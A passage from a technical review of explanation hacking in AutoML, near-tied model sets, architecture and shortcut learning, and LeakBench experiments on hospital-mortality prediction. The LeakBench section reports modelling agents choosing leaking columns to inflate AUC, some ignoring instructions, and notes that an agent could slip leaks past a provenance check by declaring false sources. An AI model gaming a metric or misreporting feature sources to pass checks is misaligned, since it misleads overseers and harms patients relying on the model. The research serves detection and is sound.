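For 20 of the 92 features, neither method found a model the researchers call defensible, and they conclude that these features resist X-hacking. However, they define "defensible" by accuracy alone, so the search may simply have failed to match the baseline forest's accuracy on those data sets.

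On 15 of the 23 data sets, directed search took less than an hour to find a model that was at least as accurate as the baseline and did not have the baseline's top feature in its top three. Eight of these searches took less than a minute. The search on the heart-disease data took 24 seconds, even though its top features had looked hard to displace in the ordinary search. Of the searches on two data sets about credit decisions, one took just over two minutes and the other took 55 minutes.

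A lender could run the same search for a good reason, to find an accurate model that relies less on postcode. If it deploys and describes the model it finds, it has reduced its reliance on postcode, at least as measured by SHAP values. It would mislead people if it deployed a different model, or if it presented the result as evidence that postcode has little to do with default. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) studies a different deception, choosing a model for which the explanation itself is false.

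Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has practised X-hacking. To detect it, they suggest that a reviewer run a separate AutoML search on the same data and plot the importance of the disputed feature across the resulting models. A published value far out in the tail of that distribution would be suspicious. The reviewer needs the raw data and a search space similar to the analyst's. A lender that had openly looked for a model with low reliance on the feature would also be expected to report an extreme value, so the check only helps if people disclose how they chose their model.

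### Redundant columns

A search can move importance away from a feature only if other columns contain the same information. Sharma and colleagues showed this in two simulations. In the first, near-tied models could shift importance from one closely correlated feature to another without losing accuracy, though noisier measurements left less room for this. In the second, the researchers could reverse the sign of a feature's SHAP values if other columns also contained its information, but not if its information was unique.

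In the income example, at a tolerance of 1%, the SHAP value of verified income can range from 0 to 0.8 when stated income is nearly a copy of it, but only from 0.72 to 0.8 when stated income is much less accurate ($e$ has a variance of 1).

AutoML software can add redundant columns to the original table. If a feature generator turns postcode into a default rate per postcode, a model can use either column, and a report that lists them separately may show little importance for postcode. Adding up the SHAP values of all the columns derived from postcode would make the model's reliance on it easier to see.

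### Comparing AutoGluon with H2O

Some AutoML packages may give an analyst more to choose from than others. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared AutoGluon and H2O on 28 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. They allowed each package two hours for each of four training and validation splits. They also released ARSA ML, a Python package that collects the models from an AutoML run, keeps those within a chosen tolerance of the best, and measures how they differ.

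One of its measures is explanation hackability. Let $R$ be the set of near-tied models, and let $R_{f,k}$ be the models in it that rank feature $f$ among their $k$ most important. The score is

$$\text{XHack} = 1 - \max_{f} \frac{|R_{f,k}|}{|R|}.$$

The score is the share of models whose top-$k$ lists leave out the feature that appears in the most lists. If that feature appears in 40% of the lists, the score is 0.6. A score of zero means that at least one feature is in every list.

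Suppose the lender makes two AutoML runs, each ending with ten near-tied models, and looks at the two most important features in each model.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with repayment history in their top two | 10 | 9 |
| Models with income in their top two | 5 | 9 |
| Models with postcode in their top two | 5 | 2 |
| Explanation hackability | 0 | 0.1 |

The first run has a perfect score of zero because every model has repayment history in its top two features. But the other feature is income in half the models and postcode in the rest, so a lender that wanted to play down postcode could pick any of the five with income. The second run has a worse score, even though eight of its ten models have the same top two features. The score depends only on the feature that the most models have in their top two, so a score of zero does not rule out disagreement about the others.

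The score's maximum also depends on the number of features in the data set. Each model lists $k$ of the $p$ features, so the most common feature must appear in at least $k/p$ of the lists, and the score can't exceed $1 - k/p$. If each model lists three of four features, the maximum is 0.25. This makes scores hard to compare between data sets, but it does not bias a comparison of two packages on the same data.

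AutoGluon and H2O had almost the same average AUC, at 0.856 and 0.852. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Their hackability scores differed much more. At small tolerances, AutoGluon's were close to zero on most data sets, while H2O's were higher and more varied. Both packages' scores rose as the tolerance widened, but H2O's stayed higher. H2O's near-tied models also disagreed more about individual cases, and Woźnica and colleagues connect this disagreement to the accuracy requirements of the EU AI Act.

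They attribute the gap to how each package builds its models, but the experiment also limited H2O to 20 models, because the server ran out of memory with more, and set no such limit for AutoGluon. AutoGluon produced larger sets of nearly tied models, many of which made similar predictions. Near copies of a model are likely to rank the same features first, so they may have brought AutoGluon's score closer to zero.

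The researchers also measured feature importance differently for the two packages. For AutoGluon, they used permutation importance for every model. For H2O, they used the package's own figures for most models, network weights for neural networks, and permutation importance for stacked ensembles. Two H2O models could therefore use the features identically and still rank them differently. Neural networks made up 12% of H2O's near-tied models at a tolerance of 1% and 30% at 15%, so some of the rise in H2O's score may come from mixing these measures. Until someone repeats the comparison with one measure and equal numbers of models, it is weak evidence that H2O users face a greater risk.

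### Near-tied models from different classes

A normal AutoML run concentrates on finding the best model and may skip many that are nearly as good. Ewald and colleagues developed a search for the set of near-tied models, which they call a CASHomon set. The name comes from CASH, the usual abbreviation for the joint choice of algorithm and settings.

The search starts with 8,000 randomly chosen configurations for each class of model, such as boosted trees or neural networks, and aims to find those with an error no more than 5% above the lowest. It tests only some of them and, as in Bayesian optimisation, uses a statistical model to estimate a range of plausible errors for each of the rest. The cut-off is also uncertain, because the lowest error isn't known in advance.

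Suppose the lowest error lies between 0.180 and 0.184. The cut-off is then between 0.1890 and 0.1932. Wherever the cut-off falls between those values, a configuration with a plausible range of 0.185 to 0.188 belongs in the set, and one with a range of 0.195 to 0.205 does not. A configuration with a range of 0.188 to 0.196 could belong or not. The search next tests the configuration that would most reduce uncertainty about these undecided cases and about which configuration is best, then updates all the ranges.

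To check their method, Ewald and colleagues calculated the error of every configuration on nine data sets, with up to 48,000 configurations per data set. On average, their search identified the near-tied models better than the alternatives did, including standard Bayesian optimisation, which looks for a single best model. Studies that take near-tied models from an ordinary AutoML run may therefore miss some of the variety among such models.

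The table gives the number of near-tied models the search found on five of the data sets. Elastic nets are linear models with a penalty on large weights, and support vector machines are classifiers that separate the outcomes with the boundary farthest from the nearest cases.

| Data set | Elastic nets | Neural networks | Support vector machines | Single trees | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
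| German Credit | 61 | 7 | 135 | 0 | 154 |
| FICO credit scoring | 33 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 288 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), yes-or-no columns | 22 | 66 | 20 | 52 | 178 |
| Breast cancer | 234 | 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bike rentals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 346 |

On the bike data, only boosted trees came close enough to the best error, so there was no choice between simple and complex models. On both credit data sets, the candidates included a linear model. The counts depend on the range of settings the researchers allowed and the configurations the search tested, so they show which classes can produce a competitive model, but not how common good models are in each class.

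Feature importance varied within and between model classes. Ewald and colleagues used permutation importance, scaled so that the top feature of each model has a value of 1. In the COMPAS data, one yes-or-no column records whether a defendant's number of prior offences falls in a certain range. This column's importance was close to 0 or 1 in most of the near-tied sparse decision trees listed by the TreeFARMS algorithm. In the set with several model classes, most values lay between 0.25 and 0.6. Someone who looked only at the trees might therefore conclude that a good model either ignores the column or depends on it more than on any other feature.

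The sparse trees were also somewhat less accurate, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of model class. The recoded data also contain more than one column based on the number of prior offences, so two trees can use different columns while relying on the same fact about the defendant. Shuffling the original count and recomputing all the columns from it would distinguish differences in the columns used from differences in the underlying facts used.

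Models with nearly equal accuracy sometimes have matching feature importances. This happened on an artificial data set called Monk 2, where a neural network predicted every case correctly. Models qualified for comparison only if their error was within 5 per cent of the lowest error, which here was zero, so all the qualifying models were perfect.

These ranges are all probably too narrow, because the search can only find models that some choice of settings produces from the given table. Many linear models with good weights, for example, can't be produced by any setting of an elastic net. Ewald and colleagues also tried only one tolerance, and a stricter one might leave a single class in the set.

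*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that gave the same yes-or-no predictions, rather than models with the same score. In 35% of its 93,510 comparisons, which covered 24 data sets, the two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings mostly agreed between models of the same class, but agreed much less between tree-based and linear models.

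The four loan applicants from the opening section help to explain this. The lender's model gives A, B, C and D risks of 4%, 20%, 12% and 44%, because a high-default postcode adds more risk for someone who has missed a payment. A linear model has to add the same amount for everyone, and the best-fitting one predicts 0%, 24%, 16% and 40%. With a cut-off of 30%, both models refuse only D. For B, the linear model's SHAP values are +12 percentage points for the missed payment and −8 for the postcode. In the lender's model they are +10 and −10, which makes the two features equally important.

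Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not remove such differences, since a linear model cannot represent an interaction between two features. The example also shows a limit of the design, because the two models agree on who gets a loan but disagree on every applicant's risk. A lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk would therefore not regard their predictions as the same.

These findings make H2O's high scores harder to explain. Most of its near-tied models were boosted trees, which should agree with each other if model class is the main cause of disagreement. Its neural networks could account for part of the result, but at a tolerance of 1% they were only 12% of the near-tied models overall. If the other models all share a top feature, the neural networks can raise the hackability score by at most 0.12. Woźnica and colleagues suggest that rankings can differ substantially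 among H2O's boosted trees, and that AutoGluon's wider mix of tree methods gives more stable rankings.

### Averaging over the near-tied models

If one model's explanation depends on which near-tied model the search happened to return, an analyst could combine the explanations of all of them. Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, do this for partial dependence plots. Let $\hat f_{m,j}(v)$ be the height of model $m$'s curve for feature $j$ at the value $v$. Their Rashomon partial dependence profile is the mean over the near-tied models:

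$$\bar f_j(v) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{m \in R} \hat f_{m,j}(v).$$

To show how uncertain this curve is, they repeatedly draw models from the set at random, with replacement, and recalculate the mean. The spread of the results gives an interval at each value of the feature. They also measure coverage, the share of values at which the best model's curve lies inside the interval.

The experiments ran H2O on 35 data sets with numerical outcomes, with a limit of 20 models and six minutes per data set. On six data sets, only one model fell within the 5% tolerance. Coverage was below 70% on 15 of the other 29, so the best model's curve often differed from the average curve.

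In data on forest fires, 21 of 22 models were within the tolerance. The average curve rose clearly with temperature, but the best model's curve fell slightly and was inside the interval at only 30% of temperatures. An analyst who looked only at the best model would have reported an effect in the opposite direction. However, nearly all the models may have tied because none of them predicts well, in which case we can't learn much about fires from either curve.

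Low coverage is partly due to the method. The interval describes uncertainty about the mean, so it shrinks as the number of models grows, even if the models differ as much as before. In the income example, ten near-tied models might include five with $w = 1$ and five with $w = 0$. The partial dependence curve for verified income is a straight line with slope 1 in the first five and slope 0 in the others. The average slope is 0.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, which contains none of the ten models' slopes.

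With only two models, one of each kind, a quarter of the random draws contain the first model twice and another quarter contain the second model twice. The interval then runs from 0 to 1 and always includes the best model. With three models, each one still has enough weight to reach the edge of a 95% interval, but with four it does not. The published results fit this pattern. Coverage was at least 96% on every data set with two or three near-tied models, and between 43% and 84% on those with four.

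Cavus and colleagues found that coverage was lower where a larger share of the models was nearly tied (a rank correlation of −0.53), and they attribute this to greater diversity among the models. Some of that correlation would appear even if diversity did not increase. Plotting every curve, or the range between the highest and lowest, would show the models' disagreement without this effect.

Averaging the curves gives the same result as averaging the models' predictions and then plotting the combined model, so the profile is an exact partial dependence plot for an ensemble that gives every near-tied model equal weight. A lender that deploys this ensemble can use the profile to describe its model. If it deploys only the best model, it needs that model's own curve to show how it treats applicants, and the other curves to see how differently a model with nearly the same error could have treated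 them.

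## Experiments on network architecture and the features learned

A neural network's structure makes some patterns easier to learn than others, so searching over structures could change which features a model uses. There is good evidence that architecture affects which features a network learns to use. There is very little evidence on whether ordinary architecture search, which ranks networks by validation score, makes them rely more on shortcuts. There is some evidence that a search with a different objective can find networks that use better features.

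### Planted patterns in fixed architectures

One way to test whether architecture matters is to plant the same misleading pattern in the training data of networks with different designs. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) did this with human-designed networks in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*. They used standard image collections, such as the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, and added a pattern, such as a small square in a corner, to between one and 5,000 training images of a single class. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points. Because nothing else in the image changes, this directly measures whether the network uses the pattern.

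Strong noise spread over the whole image had an effect with only one to three examples. Architecture made more difference with small patterns. On MNIST and a similar collection of clothing pictures, fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, could learn a small pattern from fewer than 100 examples. A convolutional network needed slightly more. Two deeper convolutional designs, ResNet and VGG16, hardly learned the small pattern, but the researchers tested these on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and shifted the images at random during training, which moved the pattern around. The full ranking therefore reflects differences in data as well as architecture, and the comparison between fully connected and convolutional networks on the same images is more reliable.

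Network size explained little of the difference in results. Three fully connected networks with 200,000 to 930,000 parameters gave similar results, and the convolutional network was less affected than the smallest of them despite having more parameters.

The reason for the difference is unclear. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri suggested that networks which react strongly to a few pixels would also pick up small patterns, and tested this by blanking out pixels. The fully connected networks reacted least, still giving the right class a probability of about 90% with half the pixels gone. Yet they were the most prone to learn small patterns. This seems to contradict the researchers' explanation, although they present it as support.

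### Learning an activation function

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* They changed only the activation function, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The usual choice is the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which earlier work had linked to simplicity bias.

They represented the curve as a linear spline, a chain of straight segments between fixed points. Typically, about 50 points $a_1, a_2, \dots$ lie evenly between −5 and 5, and the height $\psi_k$ at each point is adjustable. Between two neighbouring points the curve is

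$$g_\psi(x) = \psi_k + \frac{x - a_k}{a_{k+1} - a_k}\,(\psi_{k+1} - \psi_k).$$

For example, if the height is 0.5 at 1.0 and 0.1 at 1.2, an input of 1.05 gives 0.4. Such a curve can approximate a ReLU over that range, but it can also have waves or sudden jumps.

Two nested loops set the heights. The inner loop starts a network with random weights $\theta$ and trains it with the curve held fixed. The outer loop measures the loss on held-out data and adjusts the heights to reduce it. Then the process repeats with new random weights and a new division of the data, so that the curve does not become specific to one network. In symbols, the method looks for

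$$\psi^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\psi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\psi), \psi\big), \qquad \theta^*(\psi) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta, \psi).$$

The heights affect the held-out loss directly and by changing the weights that training produces. Tracing the second effect through all of training would take too much memory, so the software usually traces it through only the last five steps. When the search ends, the researchers fix the curve and train a new network with it, as they would with a ReLU.

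Gradient-based architecture search uses the same two loops, but it adjusts the mixture weights of the permitted operations instead of the spline's heights. It can only choose among operations listed in advance, whereas a spline can take shapes that nobody proposed. However, the spline method does not change the layers or connections.

On ordinary held-out images, the search barely changed accuracy. Starting from a ReLU, it found a curve very similar to the GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. On 16 tabular data sets, ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted trees. Learned curves closed the gap by allowing predictions to change abruptly at particular values, as they do in a tree. The most accurate version learned a separate curve for each input column. A flat curve would make the network ignore its column, so this method could drop features as well as reshape them. Teney and colleagues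 reported accuracy and the complexity of the resulting functions, but not how much each network relied on each column.

### Digits joined to photographs

To test whether the curve affects which features a network learns, the same team used images that join an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the training images, both the digit and the photograph predict the label, so every zero might appear beside an aeroplane. One test set takes the photograph from a random class so that only the digit predicts the label, and the other randomises the digit so that only the photograph does. A network that uses only the digit would have about 10% accuracy on the second test set, since there are ten classes.

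The ReLU network did no better than that. The researchers then built two validation sets in the same way as the test sets and learned a curve from each. Networks trained with these curves shifted towards the tile that was predictive in the corresponding validation set, although the training images were as ambiguous as before. A curve defined by at most a few hundred heights can hardly store what an aeroplane looks like, so the network must have learned that from the training images. This is strong evidence that architecture can affect feature preference, at least in a small network like theirs, which had a single layer of width 32.

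Accuracy on photographs stayed below that of a network trained on data where only the photograph was predictive. With enough training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit shortcut, so steering depended partly on stopping training early. Steering also worked better when the researchers limited the size of the weights, and its effect was less distinct when they replaced the photographs with pictures of house numbers.

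Steering also required validation data in which the unwanted tile was useless, so someone had to know about the shortcut and collect examples without it. Anyone with plenty of such data would probably do better to train on it directly. A learned curve could still help if there were too few examples to train a whole network, or if it worked on other data with the same kind of shortcut. Teney and colleagues do not claim to have a practical remedy.

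### Searching for fairer face recognition

Searches over architecture can also have an explicit second objective. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, searched for face recognition networks with low error and a small gap between men and women. Such a network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system matches a face to the photograph with the closest numbers. The error rate is the share of photographs whose closest match shows someone else. The rank of a photograph is the number of pictures of other people that come closer than the nearest picture of the same person, so a correct match has rank zero. The gap, which serves as the fairness measure, is the difference between the average ranks of the two groups.

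The team first trained 29 published architectures on two collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2, using various losses, optimisers and learning rates, for 355 runs in all. Among the runs with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and the gap was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. Choosing the most accurate network would therefore not reliably give the smallest gap.

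The search started from the Dual Path Network (DPN), a hand-designed architecture that had done well on both collections. DPN's repeated block contains three operations, and the search could choose each from nine options (three kinds of convolution, each in three sizes), which makes 729 possible blocks. The search also chose the loss, the optimiser and the learning rate. It used Bayesian optimisation with both objectives and trained candidates for as few as 25 passes through the data, or up to 100 for promising ones.

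| Training data | Network | Error | Gap in average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Best searched network | 3.22% | 1.96 |
| CelebA | ArcFace, an existing system | 11.30% | 4.6 |
| VGGFace2 | Searched network | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56% | 0.27 |
| VGGFace2 | Network from a second search algorithm | 4.79% | 0.41 |
| VGGFace2 | Network from a third search algorithm | 13.19% | 0.60 |

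The gain on CelebA may be much smaller than it looks, because the text of the paper gives ArcFace an error of 4.35%. On VGGFace2, the searched network had a slightly smaller gap than DPN and a slightly higher error. The last two rows show networks found by other multi-objective search algorithms. Both were worse than the human-designed DPN on both measures, so adding fairness to the objective did not guarantee a fairer network.

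The networks found by the search still performed well on new data. The one trained on VGGFace2 correctly recognised 80% of faces in a collection covering a range of ages, compared with 72% for the better of two DPN versions. The team also reports smaller gaps by race and age, neither of which the search had considered.

These results measure outcomes by group and don't show which features a network uses. Two networks could perform equally well on men and women while relying on different parts of the face. The study's closest test of features is a probe, a small classifier that predicts gender from the numbers inside a network. It was right 68–70% of the time for the searched VGGFace2 network and 86–95% for three versions of DPN. A probe can show that a network contains information about gender, but not that the network uses it to match faces. The study also didn't include a network found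 by searching for accuracy alone, so the difference could come from the changed structure and have little to do with the fairness objective.

### Less biased parts of a trained network

Instead of designing a new network, software can search for a better one inside a network that someone has already trained. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, froze all the trained weights and gave each one a gate that could switch it off. A probe tried to read the unwanted feature from the network's last internal layer. The software then adjusted the gates to minimise

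$$J = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \gamma\, I(b, \hat b),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the intended task, $b$ is the true value of the unwanted feature, $\hat b$ is the probe's guess, and $I$ measures how much the guess reveals about the true value. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two goals. The gates can be partly open at first, but the software gradually forces them fully open or shut.

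One of the data sets colours the background of each MNIST digit so that the colour matches the digit's class 99% of the time. The original network got 88.5% of digits right when the colours were random, and the probe identified the colour 98.5% of the time. After the search switched off about 46% of the weights, digit accuracy rose to 97.8% and the probe's accuracy fell to 15.7%, not far above chance. The probe's failure is more informative here than its success because the probe was the same size as the part of the network that makes the final prediction. If the probe could barely recover the colour, the final prediction probably did not depend much on it either.

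These gates also needed data without the shortcut. The researchers set them using 36,000 images with random colours, enough to train a good digit classifier from scratch. Even so, two results suggest that the gates did not learn the task themselves, and that the original training has to produce some usable knowledge of digit shapes before the gates can isolate it. When the researchers applied the same search to a network that had trained for less than one pass through the data, accuracy stayed at chance. When the colour had matched the digit 99.9% of the time in training, the search reached only 22% accuracy.

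Removing the feature can also lower average accuracy. With two misleading colours in each image, the average over four equally weighted groups fell from 59% to 36%, while accuracy in the worst group rose from 8% to 36%. Someone who expects the old colours to persist would prefer the original network.

Other work suggests that no single layer is responsible for shortcuts. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data and found that early layers contribute mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers mostly by losing the intended feature. It concludes that methods aimed at particular layers should depend on the data set and the architecture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists pruning alongside architectures designed to resist shortcuts, such as one that looks for image patches common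 in only one class.

### Does ordinary search make shortcuts worse?

Architecture search could plausibly increase a network's reliance on the easier feature. Digits are much easier to classify than photographs, so if the validation images paired the two in the same way as the training images, the validation score would favour architectures that classify digits well. But the ReLU network already relied on the digit alone, so a search could hardly have increased that reliance.

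A direct test would run an ordinary architecture search on data with a known shortcut, draw random networks from the same search space, train them all the same way, and measure how much each relies on the shortcut. Such tests seem scarce. The closest evidence is from *NAS-OoD* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2021), which compared architectures on photographs of animals and vehicles whose settings, such as grass or snow, differed between training and testing.

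| Network | Average accuracy in new settings |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, designed by people | 75.2% |
| Random architectures | 78.7% |
| Ordinary search with DARTS | 79.6% |
| Ordinary search with SNAS | 83.0% |
| Ordinary search with ISTA-NAS | 83.6% |
| Search designed for changed conditions | 85.2% |

Bai and colleagues argue that ordinary search overfits to the training conditions, but in their results all three ordinary searches beat both the hand-designed network and the random ones. This counts against the idea that ordinary search generally makes networks worse under changed conditions. It does not show whether the networks rely more on shortcuts, because a network could depend on the background as much as before and still be better at recognising animals. The results also include no measure of how much the figures would vary between runs.

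The last row of the table comes from a search that creates its own changed conditions. A second network, the generator $G$, alters the training images to make the classifier fail, subject to the constraint that they still show the same class. The search looks for the structure $\alpha$ with the lowest loss on the altered images:

$$\min_{\alpha}\, \max_{G}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\alpha), \alpha, G(x)\big).$$

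The classifier's weights $\theta$ still come from training on the original images. Unlike the method in the digit experiments, this one needs no data free of the shortcut, but it can help only if the generator happens to alter the misleading feature. Here the generator tended to change backgrounds, textures and colours. The method beat the best ordinary search by 1.5 percentage points, but by only 0.2 when the researchers dropped the requirement that the generator be able to turn an altered image back into the original. The search favoured convolutions that cover a wider area of the image. Bai and colleagues suggest that these help a network learn shapes instead of colours and textures, but they did not test which features the network used.

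More recent systems use language models to write the candidate designs. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026) describes several that propose layers and connections directly, aiming for high performance or, on small devices, low delay and power use. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) instead searched for activation functions that work well on data that differ from the training data. Their language models could write any activation function as Python code within a limit on computation. The software trained small networks on artificial data and scored each function by the networks' error on inputs outside the training range. For example, some networks were trained on polynomials with inputs between 0 and 0.5 and tested on inputs between 0.5 and 1.

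One of the functions multiplies the GELU by a term that ripples near zero:

$$\text{GELU}(x)\left(1 + \frac{\sin(\pi x)}{2\pi x}\right).$$

On a benchmark where networks learn algorithms and then apply them to larger problems, it scored 0.887, compared with 0.874 for the plain GELU and 0.862 for the ReLU. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the GELU and 0.4 points more accurate than the ReLU. The researchers picked it from nine candidates after seeing results like these, so some of its advantage may be luck.

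Functions with better scores on the artificial data often did worse elsewhere. One called Turbulent cut the error on the changed inputs to less than a third of the ReLU's, but its accuracy on ImageNet was 61%, compared with 73.5% for the ReLU. Networks process examples in batches, and Turbulent computes the average and spread of the numbers in the whole batch. In the artificial tests, every input came from a shifted range, so these statistics may have revealed the shift. The score was supposed to reward functions that work under new conditions, but the search found a shortcut specific to how the researchers had created them. Turbulent also made each prediction depend on the other examples in the batch, which no one had meant to use as an input. Vitvitskyi and colleagues recommend stopping such a search before its functions become too elaborate, or restricting what they can compute.

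## Experiments with invalid features left within reach

Researchers who know in advance which features are invalid can count how often a search selects them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this, mostly with modelling agents. A search that only optimizes a validation score usually selects the invalid features. Telling an agent not to use them works well in some experiments and barely at all in others.

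### Predicting deaths in hospital

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets the task of predicting whether a patient will die during a hospital stay. Hospital tables contain columns that staff can fill in only later, such as the length of the stay. These columns are leaking features, like "days in collections" in the lender's table.

| Data | Admissions that end in death | Time of prediction | Leaking columns |
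|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records from several hospitals | about 8% | admission | length of stay, procedures, complications that began after admission |
| MIMIC-IV, 430,731 admissions to one centre | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | length of stay, procedures, later laboratory results |
| Chinese inpatient records, 1.79 million admissions to 12 hospitals | 0.52% | admission | length of stay, procedures, diagnoses not present on admission |

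The synthetic table has seven columns, three of which leak. The researchers set the strength of the leak to match a mortality study on real records.

The two reported scores are AUC and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPRC is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged as the model flags more and more patients. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the death rate. When deaths are rare, AUPRC is more sensitive to leaks than AUC. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die, and a model flags 40 patients, 10 of whom die. If a leaking column removes 20 of the 30 false alarms, the share of flagged patients who die doubles from 25% to 50%. The share of survivors who are flagged, on which AUC depends, falls only from 3.1% to 1.0%.

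### A search with no language model

Bao and colleagues first ran forward selection, which starts with no columns and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the validation score. The search doesn't use column names or instructions, so its selections show the effect of the score alone. It picked all three leaking columns on all ten synthetic data sets. The first one entered at step 2.8 on average, so one or two valid columns usually came first. Using AUPRC as the objective gave the same selections.

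The resulting models had an average AUPRC of 0.466. Refitting the same pipeline without the leaking columns gave 0.291. On MIMIC-IV, leaking columns raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUC by only 0.07, and a developer might easily attribute that AUC gain to good modelling.

The leakage-free score probably overstates how well the leaky model would perform in practice, because it comes from retraining without the leaking columns. The leaky model could do much worse than 0.291 on patients whose length of stay is still unknown.

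Leaks can also make a search select the worse of two models. In one comparison on synthetic data, a model with the leaking columns had an AUPRC of 0.45, and a logistic regression limited to valid columns had 0.33. Without the leaks, the first model's pipeline scored 0.27.

### Agents with and without an instruction

The modelling agents could run Python code for a few steps to inspect the synthetic data. They then submitted a list of features, a model type and some settings. Bao and colleagues tested the agents under up to four conditions. The table shows how many runs used at least one leaking column.

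| Condition | DeepSeek V3 (August) | GPT-4o (August) | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (September) | GPT-6-astra (September) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUC | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Also told to predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Also warned that a program will check for leaks | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
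| Also given the program's feedback and a chance to revise | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

In the first condition, nobody told the agents when the prediction had to be made. An agent that used length of stay broke no instruction, and someone analysing past admissions might have a good reason to include it. Bao and colleagues therefore blame the objective and make no claim about the agents' intentions. Still, Claude worked out on its own that the leaking columns would not exist at admission, and excluded them even though it noticed that they raised the AUC. This was only three runs through a chat interface, and in an earlier test with a different version of the task, Claude used leaking columns in all four runs.

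The instruction made a clear difference in September, but ten runs can't show that it always works. An agent that leaks in up to 31% of runs could plausibly have no leaks in ten. The August results are also a reason for caution, especially the nine leaks in ten runs with DeepSeek V3. The raw logs from August are unavailable, and the models, interfaces and test software all changed between the two months. Better models may explain the improvement, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

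The researchers first ran the September test with a limit of five steps, but DeepSeek failed to produce a readable submission in seven of ten runs without the instruction and in two of ten with it. They raised the limit to eight steps and treated the new batch as the main result. In the first batch, leaks were also less common with the instruction, occurring in none of the eight readable runs with it and in all three without it.

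Four smaller models that ran on local computers also chose leaking columns. Each was given two versions of the prompt, neither with an instruction about timing, and chose at least one leaking column with both. On the Chinese hospital records, a local agent built a model with an AUPRC of 0.28, which fell to 0.14 without the leaking columns. The agent dropped those columns when told to predict at admission, though this was a single run.

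Readable column names may help an agent avoid leaks. When the researchers gave one of the small models the original names, it leaked in three of five runs. With names such as "f_01", it leaked in both runs that produced a readable submission, and with misleading names it leaked in all three. There were very few runs, and the agents had no instruction about timing. But an agent told to use only information from admission would have trouble complying if it couldn't tell what a column contained.

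### Tracing each feature to its sources

To detect leaks, Bao and colleagues wrote a program that checks each feature's provenance. Let $t_j$ be the time when source column $j$ becomes available and $t_{\text{pred}}$ the time of the prediction. The column's availability is

$$A_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \le t_{\text{pred}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{\text{derived}} = \min_{j \in \text{sources}} A_j$$

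is the availability of a feature computed from several columns. Because the rule takes the minimum, one unavailable source makes the whole feature unavailable. A derived feature with no declared sources also fails. Here is how the rule would treat some features in the lender's table.

| Derived feature | Declared sources | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income divided by average income in the postcode | income, postcode | passes |
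| Risk score from repayment history and days in collections | repayment history, days in collections | fails |
| The same risk score | none | fails |
| The same risk score | repayment history only | passes, wrongly |

The last row shows the check's main weakness, which is that an agent can get a leak past it by declaring false sources. The software can reduce this risk by working out the sources from the code the agent ran, but the check still misses some leaks that arise while that code prepares the data, such as when it scales a column using statistics from the whole data set.

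The provenance check found the leaks in all ten forward-selection runs, both before and after the researchers renamed the columns. A filter with a list of forbidden names found them in all ten runs with the original names but in none after the renaming. The filter also missed a leaking column once it was part of a combined "risk" feature, but the provenance check caught it.

The check made no mistakes on 90 test submissions. However, the tests treat the availability labels as correct, so they show that the program applies its rule properly but would not reveal a wrong label. The labels are certain for the synthetic data because the researchers generated it. For the real hospital data, the researchers inferred the labels from the timing and meaning of each field, and clinicians have not yet validated them.

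Bao and colleagues see an advantage in the check needing no list of forbidden columns. But someone still has to record when each source column becomes available, which takes much the same knowledge as writing that list. The practical benefits are that a column's timestamp carries over to every feature an agent computes from that column, and that the same timestamps work for different prediction times.

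The rule also works poorly for target-encoded features such as the default rate per postcode. This rate is calculated from the postcode and the outcome column, and a new applicant's outcome is unknown when the lender decides. If the agent declares both sources, the feature fails, even though the lender knows how its earlier loans turned out. If the agent declares only the postcode, the feature passes, even if the calculation includes the applicant's own outcome. Handling this properly requires tracking which rows, as well as which columns, each value comes from.

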